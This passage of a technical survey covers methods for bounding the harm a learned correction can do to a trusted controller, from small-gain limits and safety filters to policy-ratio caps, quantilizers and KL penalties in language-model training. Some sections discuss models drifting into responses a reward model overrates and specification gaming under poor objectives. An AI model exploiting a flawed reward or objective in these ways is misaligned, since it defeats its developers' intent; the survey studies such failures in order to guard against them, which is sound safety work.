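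A model can also become wrong because the system changes. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) covers networks in which units join and leave, such as small power grids. Each unit has its own learned correction and exchanges signals with its neighbours. These exchanges form loops among the corrections, so the corrections can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. Saccani and colleagues choose the weights so that the gain of the whole set stays below a fixed value throughout training.

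Saccani and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One uses only information about neighbouring units, so after the network changes, only the units whose connections changed need new gain settings. The other uses a bound on the whole network, which can allow larger corrections but usually has to be recalculated after a change. In a simulated power grid, the corrections improved how the voltage settled after changes in load or connections. They stress that the basic guarantee is "strictly nominal", meaning that it assumes an exact model of the network, including after it changes.

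### When the controller sees only part of the state

A controller that cannot measure the whole state has to estimate it. An *observer* does this by running a model alongside the real system, usually adjusting its estimate as measurements arrive. The correction receives the difference between the actual measurement and the observer's prediction.

In a linear system, a correction changes the real state and the estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. In a nonlinear system, an action's effect can depend on the state, so if a disturbance has separated the real state from the estimate, the same correction can change them by different amounts. The correction then influences the difference, which is its own input, even though the model is exact.

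Barbara and colleagues use the system x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t) to show what can go wrong. Without a correction, a steady disturbance of 2 brings the state to 4 from every starting point. Their observer estimates the state using the same equation without the disturbance, and it ignores the measurements. The correction is min(0, 2.5 − 5e), where e is the real state minus the estimate.

With the correction, the same disturbance can lead to different outcomes depending on where the system starts. If the state starts at 0 and the estimate at −1, the state settles at about −1.4. If the state starts at −1 and the estimate at 0, the state cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The system has lost *incremental stability*, the property that runs with the same inputs converge and small changes in the inputs have small effects. An engineer who tested only the first starting point would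 not find the cycle.

The state remains bounded. Each step at least halves the existing gap between the state and the estimate, and the disturbance adds at most 2, so the gap ends up no larger than 4 whatever the correction does. A bounded gap produces a bounded correction. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which different runs with the same inputs end up within a band whose width is proportional to the disturbance. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) had already shown in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems* that the runs converge when there is no unknown disturbance.

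In this example the controller could measure the whole state, so the designer could fix the problem by restarting the prediction from the measured state at every step. This is impossible when some of the state is hidden. The designer can then restore incremental stability by limiting the correction's gain, so a size limit can be necessary even with an exact model.

### Stable but outside the safe range

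None of these guarantees keeps the state within a safe range. With an exact model and q = 10, the one-variable loop is stable, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state past the safe limit of 1 on the second step and then towards 2.2.

To find the safe limit, suppose the correction's gain on the reconstructed disturbance is at most g, and the model error is e. Starting from zero, the small-gain calculation bounds the state by

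0.1(1 + g)/(0.5 − eg).

The state stays safe as long as this is no greater than 1, which requires g to be at most 0.4/(0.1 + e).

| Model error e | Gain must be below this for stability | Largest gain that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

Reducing the model error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the stability limit tenfold but the safe limit by only 80%. Even with a perfect model, the safe gain is at most 4. The reconstructed disturbance then never exceeds 0.1, so the correction can reach 0.4, which is also the amplitude limit for a correction that responds to the state. Changing the correction's input removes the stability limit, but a large enough correction in the wrong direction is still unsafe.

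Furieri and colleagues saw the same gap between stability and safety in their vehicle simulations. They added a rule that neither vehicle could go more than 0.1 beyond its target in one direction. With a stable correction trained without this rule, the vehicles broke it 67.49% of the time on average. Adding a penalty for moving towards the forbidden region reduced this to 5.43%, but a penalty cannot guarantee that the vehicles never break the rule. They describe building such limits into M as an open problem.

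Later work adds explicit constraints. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds limits on states and actions into the design of the neural controller. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) adds a projection step, which replaces any correction outside a permitted set with one inside it.

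## Checking each action or update against a safety certificate

In the one-variable loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t) + w(t), the amplitude limit is 0.4 because a larger correction could push x out of the safe range when x is already at its edge. The same limit applies at x = 0, where much larger corrections would be safe. A controller that checks each correction separately can allow those larger corrections.

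### Safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between the learned policy and the system. It accepts a proposed action if a safe continuation would exist afterwards, and otherwise changes it. The base policy can supply that continuation. In the one-variable loop, the base policy keeps the state between −1 and 1 from any starting point in that range, so the filter only has to check that the next state is also in that range. The disturbance can shift the state by up to 0.1 in either direction, so 0.5x + v must lie between −0.9 and 0.9.

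At x = 0, the filter allows corrections of up to 0.9 in either direction. At x = 0.8, it allows anything from −1.3 to 0.5, so a correction can push the state back harder than it can push it out. If the network proposes 0.7 there, the filter applies 0.5 instead. NASA's disengagement monitor on the F-15 acted only after a measurement crossed its limit, whereas a filter acts on a prediction.

The filter guarantees safety but not a return to the target. A learned policy could hold the state at 0.9 forever without triggering the filter.

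The filter must check more than whether the next state is safe, because some permitted states lead inevitably to forbidden ones. Suppose the motor in the one-variable loop is too weak for the total action u to exceed 0.25. At x = 0.8, a full push towards the centre leaves the state at 0.71, and a disturbance of 0.1 brings it to 0.81. If the disturbance persists, the state leaves the safe range on the ninth step whatever the controller does. The controller can guarantee permanent safety only from states within 0.75 of the target. These states form the *maximal safe set*, and the filter has to keep the system inside it.

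Designers often can't compute this set, so many filters simulate a backup policy instead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters by the states in which each does not override the learned policy. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter must also meet the controller's deadlines, use up-to-date state estimates and have a feasible alternative ready.

### When a filter costs no performance

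Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a permissive enough filter does not limit what a policy can learn, though many researchers expect it to. They call an action safe if every state it can lead to lies in the maximal safe set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. In the one-variable loop with a strong motor, clipping v to the range above is a perfect filter.

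With a perfect filter, the system stays safe throughout training, and any learning algorithm that normally converges still converges. The theorem's main claim is that if the final policy's expected long-run reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered system, then the policy and filter together achieve a reward within ε of that of the best policy that is always safe.

The proof, in the paper's extended version (2025), compares a learner that may propose any action, subject to the filter, with one that may choose only safe actions. The same set of actions reaches the system in both cases, so the best achievable value of a state satisfies the same equation. That value is the maximum, over all safe actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Discounting makes this equation a contraction, like the one in Zames's work, so it has only one solution and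 the best achievable value is the same for both learners.

The theorem assumes that training starts inside the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, rewards and filter do not change over time. The learning algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold with the filter on, and the same filter must be used in training and in use. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that did not account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system oscillate. The theorem does not bound how long learning takes.

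The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside four walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could stop safely. Because a stationary car stays safe, this finite simulation proves lasting safety if its predictions are correct. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training on either task, across five random seeds. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. With either filter, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the standard methods.

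*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots. Each filter must keep its own robot safe whatever the opponent does. If neither robot can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This competitive guarantee covers only opponents that also stay safe.

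### When the filter is wrong

A filter whose safe set is too small still keeps the system safe, but the performance theorem no longer applies. If the one-variable filter kept the state within 0.5 of the target, training could not produce a good policy for a task that rewards a state of 0.8.

An inaccurate model can make the filter unsafe. Suppose the filter assumes a growth factor of 1.1 when the true factor is 1.2. It then allows corrections up to 0.9 − 0.4x, which can take the state from 1 to 1.1, and repeating the largest allowed correction brings it close to 1.11. Reserving another 0.1 for the model error restores the guarantee but reduces the largest correction at x = 0 from 0.9 to 0.8. How large a correction the filter can safely allow therefore depends on a proven bound on its prediction error.

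In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured how quickly a filter's benefit disappears as its model gets worse. The base policies were vision-language-action models controlling simulated robot arms. An episode was unsafe if, for example, the arm moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres. The filter used an exact copy of the simulator to test the policy's next ten actions. If it predicted a violation, it tested 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it also tried two short lifting motions.

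On one set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the exact filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. The filter looked only half a second ahead, so it could not guarantee that a safe continuation existed after that. Bolla then added random errors to the object positions that the filter used. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 34% of the safety gain on LIBERO-10 and 70% on another set, LIBERO-Spatial. Part of the loss arose because the filter's inputs placed some objects already past the 5-millimetre limit, so it could not flag further movement.

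The filter needed a more accurate model to choose a safe alternative than to recognise an unsafe plan. On LIBERO-Spatial, using a model with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, it still identified unsafe plans well. But when safe alternatives existed, it picked one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% using the exact model and 28% for a random choice. In 43% of the cases where the policy's original plan was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe, so a filter limited to the policy's own proposals would often have no safe option.

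Some filters adjust how cautious they are based on their recent errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that judges safety by the worst case within an uncertainty range, and widens that range as its prediction errors grow. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe a filter that switches to a learned safe policy when its range of plausible safety values includes unsafe ones. They prove that the filter's long-run rate of misjudging this range stays at or below a limit the designer chooses. They call this a soft guarantee because a single misjudgement can still cause a failure.

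Another design blends the two policies instead of checking actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues) takes a weighted average of a model-based safe action and a learned one. The weight starts almost entirely on the safe action and shifts toward the learned one, state by state, as the learned policy improves. In four simulated tasks, this method had no failures in its first 100 training episodes, while ordinary residual policy learning averaged 3.6 to 7.8 failures.

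Tian and colleagues also varied two parameters of a simulated patient whose blood glucose the policy had to control. Failures appeared only when both parameters were at most three-eighths of the values in the safe controller's model, but in the worst cases all 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused these failures because its model was misleading. Blending also provides no lasting check on the learned policy, because the weight on the safe action should fall to zero where that policy becomes optimal.

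### Projecting each weight update

A filter has to run for as long as the policy does. Cao and colleagues instead check each change to the network's weights during training, so the finished policy can run without a filter. Their learned residual is added to the certified controller and starts at zero.

Let θ be the network's weights, and write each safety condition as g(θ) ≤ 0. For example, g could measure how far the certified controller's Lyapunov function falls short of its required decrease in a simulated run. Training proposes a change Δ to the weights. Cao and colleagues assume that, for small changes, g differs from a straight-line prediction by at most (ℓ/2)|Δ|², where ℓ is a constant. The new weights are then safe if

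g(θ) + (slope of g) · Δ + (ℓ/2)|Δ|² ≤ 0.

The algorithm *projects* the proposed change by replacing it with the closest change that satisfies this condition. For example, suppose there is a single weight, g is −0.1, the slope of g is 1 and ℓ is 2. The condition becomes Δ + Δ² ≤ 0.1, so a proposed change of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.09. A change of −0.5 stays the same because it moves away from the limit. The largest permitted step towards the limit shrinks to zero as g approaches zero.

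Simulated runs give the value of g but not its slope. The algorithm therefore stores recent weight changes with their measured safety values and combines them to build each new change. The size of this calculation depends on the number of stored changes and safety conditions, not the number of weights, so it stays manageable for large networks. The algorithm then tests the new weights in simulation. If they fail, it raises ℓ and tries again.

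The first policy is the certified controller, which passes the safety checks, and an update is accepted only if the new policy passes them too. Every policy in the sequence therefore passes the checks. As before, this proves safety only for the simulated runs.

In one experiment, the policy had to push an object to a target on a line. Cao and colleagues trained it to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, which was aggressive and made random errors. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but kept the base controller's ability to reach the target, an ability the expert lost over a substantial part of the state space.

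The method's main limitation is that projection can only alter the changes that training produces, not find better ones, so progress can stall near the limit. Checking the weights also does not protect against a hardware fault like the F-15's hardover, which a filter on a separate processor could catch. Some methods for fine-tuning language models also project weight updates, using directions associated with safe behaviour.

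### A budget for each policy change

Testing an update in simulation requires an accurate simulator. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) instead measure the model's error on the real system and use it to set a filter's safety margin, r. The filter works as long as the error stays below r throughout a run.

The measurement uses *conformal prediction*. The engineer runs the current policy many times from random starting states, records the largest model error in each run and finds a value q that is above this error in about 90% of the runs. The largest error in a new run with the same policy is then about 90% likely to be below q. But changing the margin to q also changes the policy, and the new policy can take the system into states where the model is less accurate.

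Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay above zero. The model predicts that a positive action raises x, but it actually lowers x. The original policy always uses an action of −0.3, so x rises and the system is safe. The measured errors are large, so the margin is about 1.34. The filter applies a strong positive action to satisfy this margin, and x ends up below zero in every run.

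Their solution is to include a budget for the effect of the policy change. They assume that changing the margin from r to r′ raises the worst error in any run by at most κ|r′ − r|. The new margin must therefore satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For example, if the old margin is 1, the measured q is 1.2 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is about 1.29. The extra 0.09 over q covers the runs that the new policy will produce. If q is 0.8 instead, the margin can fall only to about 0.85. With high confidence over the measured runs, the new policy is safe with at least the chosen probability, provided its runs have the same length and its starting states come from the same distribution.

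The constant κ combines how strongly the margin affects the actions and how strongly the actions affect the error. The bound on the second effect grows exponentially with the length of the run, so in long tasks even a small policy change can use up a large budget. The proof that the margin settles near its ideal value also requires κ to be below one-third. Engineers can instead estimate the sensitivity from data, with somewhat less confidence in the result.

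In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used κ = 0.3 and aimed to keep the model error within the margin in at least 90% of runs. Their method did so in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% when they reset the margin to q each time and 66.8% when they measured it only once. None of the three methods caused a collision, so the test supports the error bound but doesn't show that the budget prevented any collisions. In another test, the controller failed to stabilise an inverted pendulum without a margin.

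### Filtering the outputs of generative models

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed applying safety filters to generative AI. In its example, an assistant whose advice could lead to a microwave accident should change its answer in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a working filter. The table shows how its parts correspond to those of the one-variable filter.

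| Part | One-variable loop | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| State | x | An internal representation of recent observations and actions |
| Action | The correction v | A generated command or message |
| Dynamics | The equation for x(t+1) | How the world, including any user, responds |
| Failure | x outside −1 to 1 | A harmful outcome, such as a collision or overspending |
| Check | Whether the next state is safe | A learned estimate of how close to failure the system will come |
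| Fallback | The base policy | A language model trained to avoid failure |

Most existing filters for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing to act can be dangerous, as when a model is steering a car towards an obstacle. They therefore used reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes to train a small language model that predicts failure and supplies a safer action.

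In a simulated driving task, this model received only text descriptions of the road. When it chose every action, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similar controller with access to the car's exact position failed in 13.2%. In a shopping task, the model had to remove items from a cart to meet a $50 budget, and it succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model with no special training for the task, did equally well.

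The filter's logic applies to language models, but without the proof, because a perfect filter requires the exact maximal safe set and this one relies on a learned estimate with no proven error bound. The text may also omit details that matter for safety, so the same description can fit both safe and unsafe situations. In the driving test, the model correctly rejected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues add that training requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many applications lack.

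They also tested the filter as an adviser to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The filter already had the correct steering direction and had to phrase it persuasively. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, because a correct fallback cannot prevent a crash if the driver ignores it.

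## Limiting how much likelier the new policy may make any action

A safety filter needs a model to predict where each action leads, and Cao and colleagues' method needs a simulator to test each weight update. An engineer without either can still measure how often the base policy fails and compare the new policy's action probabilities with the base policy's. Together, these are enough for a safety guarantee.

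Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove a bound on the new policy's failure rate for tasks that come in episodes, such as a robot's drive from a starting point to a goal. Suppose that the base policy fails in at most a fraction ε of episodes and that an episode lasts at most T steps. If, in every state, the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, then it fails in at most a fraction εαᵀ of episodes. The cap α limits how far the correction can change the base policy's behavior. At α = 1 the two policies have to be identical, because making one action less likely always makes another more likely.

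### Multiplying along an episode

The probability of a particular episode is a product of the probability of its starting state and two factors for each step:

π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here a and s are the actions and states, and p is the probability that the environment responds with the next state. Replacing the base policy doesn't change the starting state or any p. Each of the T policy factors grows by a factor of at most α, so no episode becomes more than αᵀ times as likely. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all episodes that end in failure, so it also grows by a factor of at most αᵀ. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing p, because p is the same for both policies.

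Cloete and colleagues prove a more general version that also lets the environment change, as long as no combination of action and next state becomes more than α times as likely. This condition is hard for a physical system to meet. If the disturbance in the one-variable loop is random but never larger than 0.1, even a slightly different growth factor makes some previously impossible next states possible, so no finite α is large enough.

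Base policies without randomness cause the same problem. The base policy u = −0.7x takes only one action in each state, so any other action the new policy can take is infinitely more likely than under the base policy. The method therefore works only for base policies that choose their actions at random.

### Where the exponent comes from

For example, a robot that drifts left with probability 0.8 at each of 21 steps, and hits an obstacle only if it drifts left every time, fails in 0.8²¹, or 0.92%, of episodes. A new policy with α = 1.12 can raise the probability of drifting left to 0.896, which increases the failure rate to 10%, by a factor of 1.12²¹, or about 10.8. Cloete and colleagues' bound is exact in this example, although they write that it is exact only when α = 1.

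Many failures are not like this. If a robot fails by taking a single fatal action, and the base policy takes that action with the same small probability at every step, an α of 1.12 raises a failure rate of 0.9% to only about 1%. But the engineer knows only how often whole episodes fail, which isn't enough to distinguish the two robots. The new policy might also steer towards states where the base policy makes more mistakes.

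The small-gain result does not depend on the length of the episode, because the base loop halves the effect of each push at every later step. The ratio bound does not use any such fact about the environment, so it has to allow for changes that accumulate over the whole episode.

### Measuring the base policy's failure rate

To find ε, the engineer runs the base policy N times and counts the failures. A policy that fails in a fraction ε of episodes has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ of completing N independent runs without a failure. If no run fails, the engineer chooses a small probability β of being wrong and solves (1 − ε)ᴺ = β for ε. With 10,000 failure-free runs and β set to one in ten million, ε is 0.0016.

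If some runs fail, the engineer instead finds the ε at which seeing so few failures would have probability β. Cloete and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.009 from about 10,000 runs with the same β. By their formula, that bound corresponds to about 45 failures, so the observed failure rate was about half the bound.

The runs have to use the final base policy, in the same environment and starting from the same distribution of states as the new policy will face. In this experiment the base policy failed several times during training, but those failures don't count against the final version because they came from earlier ones.

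### Keeping the new policy under the cap

Cloete and colleagues use policies that draw each action from a normal distribution, whose centre and width depend on the state. Suppose that the base policy's distribution has standard deviation σ, the new one has standard deviation s, and their centres are a distance m apart. The largest ratio between the two is

(σ/s) × exp(m²/(2(σ² − s²))).

This formula holds only if s is smaller than σ, so the new policy must be less random than the base policy. If the new distribution were wider, or equally wide with a different centre, it would make extreme actions likelier by a factor that grows without limit.

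For a single action, α = 1.12 lets the distribution's centre move by at most 0.11σ, and a shift that large requires the distribution to narrow by about 5%. At α = 100, the centre can move by 2.5σ if the distribution shrinks to about a third of its original width. When a robot chooses several actions at once, their ratios multiply, and α limits the product.

A task policy trained for performance will usually break the cap. At every step, a small optimisation program replaces the policy's action distribution with the closest permitted one, measured by KL divergence. This projection takes a few milliseconds on a desktop computer. If the program finds no solution, the robot can use the base policy for that step.

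In the formula, the permitted shift is proportional to σ, so a more random base policy leaves more room for change. But added randomness can make the base policy fail more often, which raises ε. Cloete and colleagues trained their base policy to succeed with high probability while staying as exploratory as possible.

### A robot that has to reach its goal faster

The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a circular goal without entering a circular hazard. Running out of time also counted as a failure. The new policy had to reach the goal as quickly as possible, which favors routes close to the hazard.

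Because the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, the experiments used short episodes. The robot chose an action only a tenth as often as is normal in the simulator. The time limit was also cut from 100 steps to 21, since the trained base policy needed only about 14 on average. A shorter limit turns some slow successes into failures and so raises ε, but it lowers the exponent. Of all the limits up to 100, 21 allowed the largest α before the bound reached 1. Choosing the limit from the same runs that determine ε weakens the confidence slightly, because the chance of error rises from one in ten million to at most one in 100,000.

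They tested two task policies. They trained the first in advance without regard for the hazard, so it drove straight at the goal, and projected it only at deployment. They trained the second with *Projected PPO*, a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO in which only the projected policy acts, even during training, so every policy the robot runs while learning is under the cap. For each value of α, they ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and calculated a second bound from the failures they saw.

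| Cap α | Bound calculated in advance | Bound from 1,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 |
| 1.25 | about 1 | about 0.025 |

The figure of 0.025 is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the measured rate. It is higher than 0.009 even at α = 1, where the robot runs the base policy, because 1,000 episodes can't support as strong a conclusion as 10,000. With β at one in ten million, even 1,000 episodes without a failure would give a bound of 0.016. For α below about 1.05, the bound calculated in advance is lower, although it requires no test of the new policy. As α rises above that, the bound calculated in advance quickly becomes far too pessimistic.

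The guaranteed improvement was small. At α = 1.12, the average length of a successful episode fell from 14.0 steps to about 13.7, or 2.1%, while the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate rose from under 1% to 10%.

Much larger caps improved performance but gave no guarantee. At α = 100, the pre-trained policy cut the average episode to about 11.3 steps, but its typical path went through the hazard and it failed far more often. The policy trained with projection took about 12.0 steps, 14.3% fewer than the base policy, and its test bound was still about 0.025. It mostly made its actions less random and kept its typical path outside the hazard.

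Cloete and colleagues attribute the difference to training with the projection in place, which teaches the policy to perform well after projection. This is plausible, but the two policies also differed in other ways. Entering the hazard normally ends the episode, but to save time the researchers let the pre-trained policy keep driving during training. That policy therefore had much less reason to learn to go around the hazard. In either case, the only evidence that a policy is safe at α = 100 is its 1,000 test episodes.

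### How the permitted change shrinks with length

To keep the guaranteed failure rate at or below 0.1 when the base policy's bound is 0.009, αᵀ can be at most 11.1. The table shows the largest cap that satisfies this and how far it lets the mean of a single normally distributed action move, in base-policy standard deviations.

| Steps in an episode | Largest α | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
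| 21 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 0.0024 |

For episodes longer than a few steps, the permitted shift is inversely proportional to the episode's length. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, and a language model takes at least 1,000 steps to write a page or two. With a cap of 1.0024, the new policy would be almost indistinguishable from the base policy in any one state.

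A safer base policy helps only logarithmically. If the bound on its failure probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.009, the largest allowable α for 21 steps would rise from 1.12 to 1.39. Establishing that bound with the same confidence would take about 161,000 runs without a failure.

### Limiting total variation instead

The total variation between two policies in a given state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If it never exceeds d in any state, replacing the base policy with the new one adds at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ to the probability of failure over T steps.

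The proof runs the two policies side by side. At each step, it draws their actions jointly so that each policy keeps its own probabilities but the two actions agree with probability at least 1 − d. While the actions agree, both policies can receive the same response from the environment, so they stay in the same state. The two runs are then identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ. The new policy can fail only if the base policy also fails or the two runs differ. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same kind of argument to bound the effect of a policy update on reward.

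This bound is also exact in the worst case. If the base policy never fails and the new policy takes a fatal action with probability d at each step, the new policy's failure probability is 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ. The ratio bound gives no guarantee here, because the base policy never takes that action and so no finite α covers the increase.

Two examples with 21 steps and a base bound of 0.009 show when each bound is the tighter:

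- A new policy makes half of the base policy's actions 5% likelier and the other half 5% less likely. The ratio bound is 0.025. The total variation is also 0.025 at each step, which adds up over the episode to a bound of 0.42.
- A new policy makes a one-in-a-million action 100 times as likely and barely changes the rest. The ratio bound is far above 1. The total variation is only about 0.0001, which gives a bound of about 0.011.

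The ratio bound is tighter for small changes spread over many actions, and the total variation bound is tighter for large changes to very rare actions. If the engineer knows only that the ratio stays below α, the total variation could be as high as 1 − 1/α, and the ratio bound is then tighter whenever it is below 1. At α = 1.12 and 21 steps, the ratio bound is 0.1 and the total variation bound is about 0.92.

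A reliable base policy also helps more under the ratio bound, which multiplies the base failure rate, whereas the other bound adds to it. Under the additive bound, d can be at most 0.0045 to keep the failure rate within 0.1 for 21 steps. The mean of a normally distributed action can then move by only 0.011 standard deviations, a tenth of what the ratio cap allows. A perfect base policy would raise the limit on d only to 0.005. Under either bound, the permitted change per step still shrinks in proportion to episode length.

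### One cap for a whole decision

The compounding disappears if the cap applies once, to the choice of a whole plan. Jessica Taylor proposed a method of this kind, the *quantilizer*, for objectives that leave something out. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If its objective does not mention market crashes, the action with the highest score could cause one.

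A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it discards the lower 90% of the distribution and makes the remaining actions ten times as likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The same bound applies to the probability of a forbidden action, which is the expected harm when forbidden actions count as 1 and all others as 0. If the base policy takes forbidden actions with probability 0.009, a 0.1-quantilizer takes them with probability at most 0.09.

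A bad scoring rule makes the quantilizer perform badly, but it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on every possible cost achieves a higher expected score. This is because the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions all the probability the cap of 1/q allows, until the probabilities add up to one.

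*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends this approach to tasks with many steps by counting the choice of a whole policy as one action. For the robot, a failure limit of 0.1 then allows a cap of 11.1 on the whole episode. The new policy could use that entire allowance on a single step, for instance to choose a different first turn. A cap of 1.12 on each of 21 steps has the same product but forces the policy to spread its changes evenly. However, to use the whole-episode cap, the quantilizer has to compare complete plans before it starts. If it chooses afresh at each step, the factors multiply again, and even q = 0.5 allows the failure rate to grow by a factor of up to two million over 21 steps. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

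The cap limits how much likelier an action can become but not how much less likely. Carey shows that this matters when the written objective omits benefits as well as costs, because a quantilizer may drop a rare action of the base policy that brings a very large omitted benefit. When such benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor objectives. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring part of a set of human recordings. In all three games, they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the poor one. But a quantilizer clearly beat a network that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two games, the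 quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

These networks only approximate a quantilizer. Each learned from a limited number of recordings, and nothing stopped it from making some actions more than 1/q times as likely. Cloete and colleagues' projection enforces the 1/q cap on the policy that actually runs.

### Choosing the cap from the base policy's record

The ratio bounds are for the worst case, in which the new policy favours exactly the actions that lead to failure. Records of the base policy's decisions may show that it does not. Suppose the base policy failed in 9 of 1,000 recorded decisions, and the new policy would make those nine actions half as likely while making some successful actions 50 times as likely. The worst-case bound on the chance of failure in one decision would be 50 × 0.009, or 0.45. Weighting each recorded failure by the ratio of the new probability to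 the old gives an estimate of 0.0045 for the same chance.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this weighting to choose the cap. The user states a tolerable risk, and the method considers a range of caps from cautious to aggressive. It adds a conservative adjustment and requires every more cautious cap to pass as well, because picking the most aggressive cap that looks safe would favour risk estimates that happened to be too low. When the policy runs, it proposes actions and randomly rejects some, so that the actions it takes follow the capped distribution.

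The expected loss provably stays within the stated risk with a finite amount of data if the environment stays the same and the calibration is stable, meaning that replacing one recorded decision changes the result only slightly. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit even improved the search, because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible molecules.

The record is most useful for actions that the base policy takes fairly often. If the base policy took an action only once in 1,000 decisions and succeeded, that one success is weak evidence of what would happen if the new policy took the action 50 times as often. Over a long episode the weights multiply from step to step, as the ratios do in Cloete and colleagues' proof, so a few recorded episodes can dominate the estimate.

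## Penalising divergence from a base model that imitates a trusted policy

Developers of language models tend to penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the model they started from, and rarely cap how much likelier each action may become. Unlike the base policies in flight computers and robots, the starting model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust.

### Why training includes the penalty

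In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses as they would. The language model then trains to earn high scores. But the reward model is reliable only for responses like those people compared, and without restraint the language model can drift into odd responses that the reward model overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a penalty for diverging from the base model keeps the language model where the scores are reliable and the writing is reasonable.

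Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training code usually applies it to each token, a word or piece of a word. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token costs β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and the reward arrives at the end of the response.

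The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 22,000.

A penalty on divergence can imply a limit on it, even though it doesn't set one directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic check gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. If the model starts with a pass rate of p and training follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. For a pass rate of one half and β = 0.05, a value Lambert reports from current training code, the limit is 10 nats.

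### What a KL limit proves

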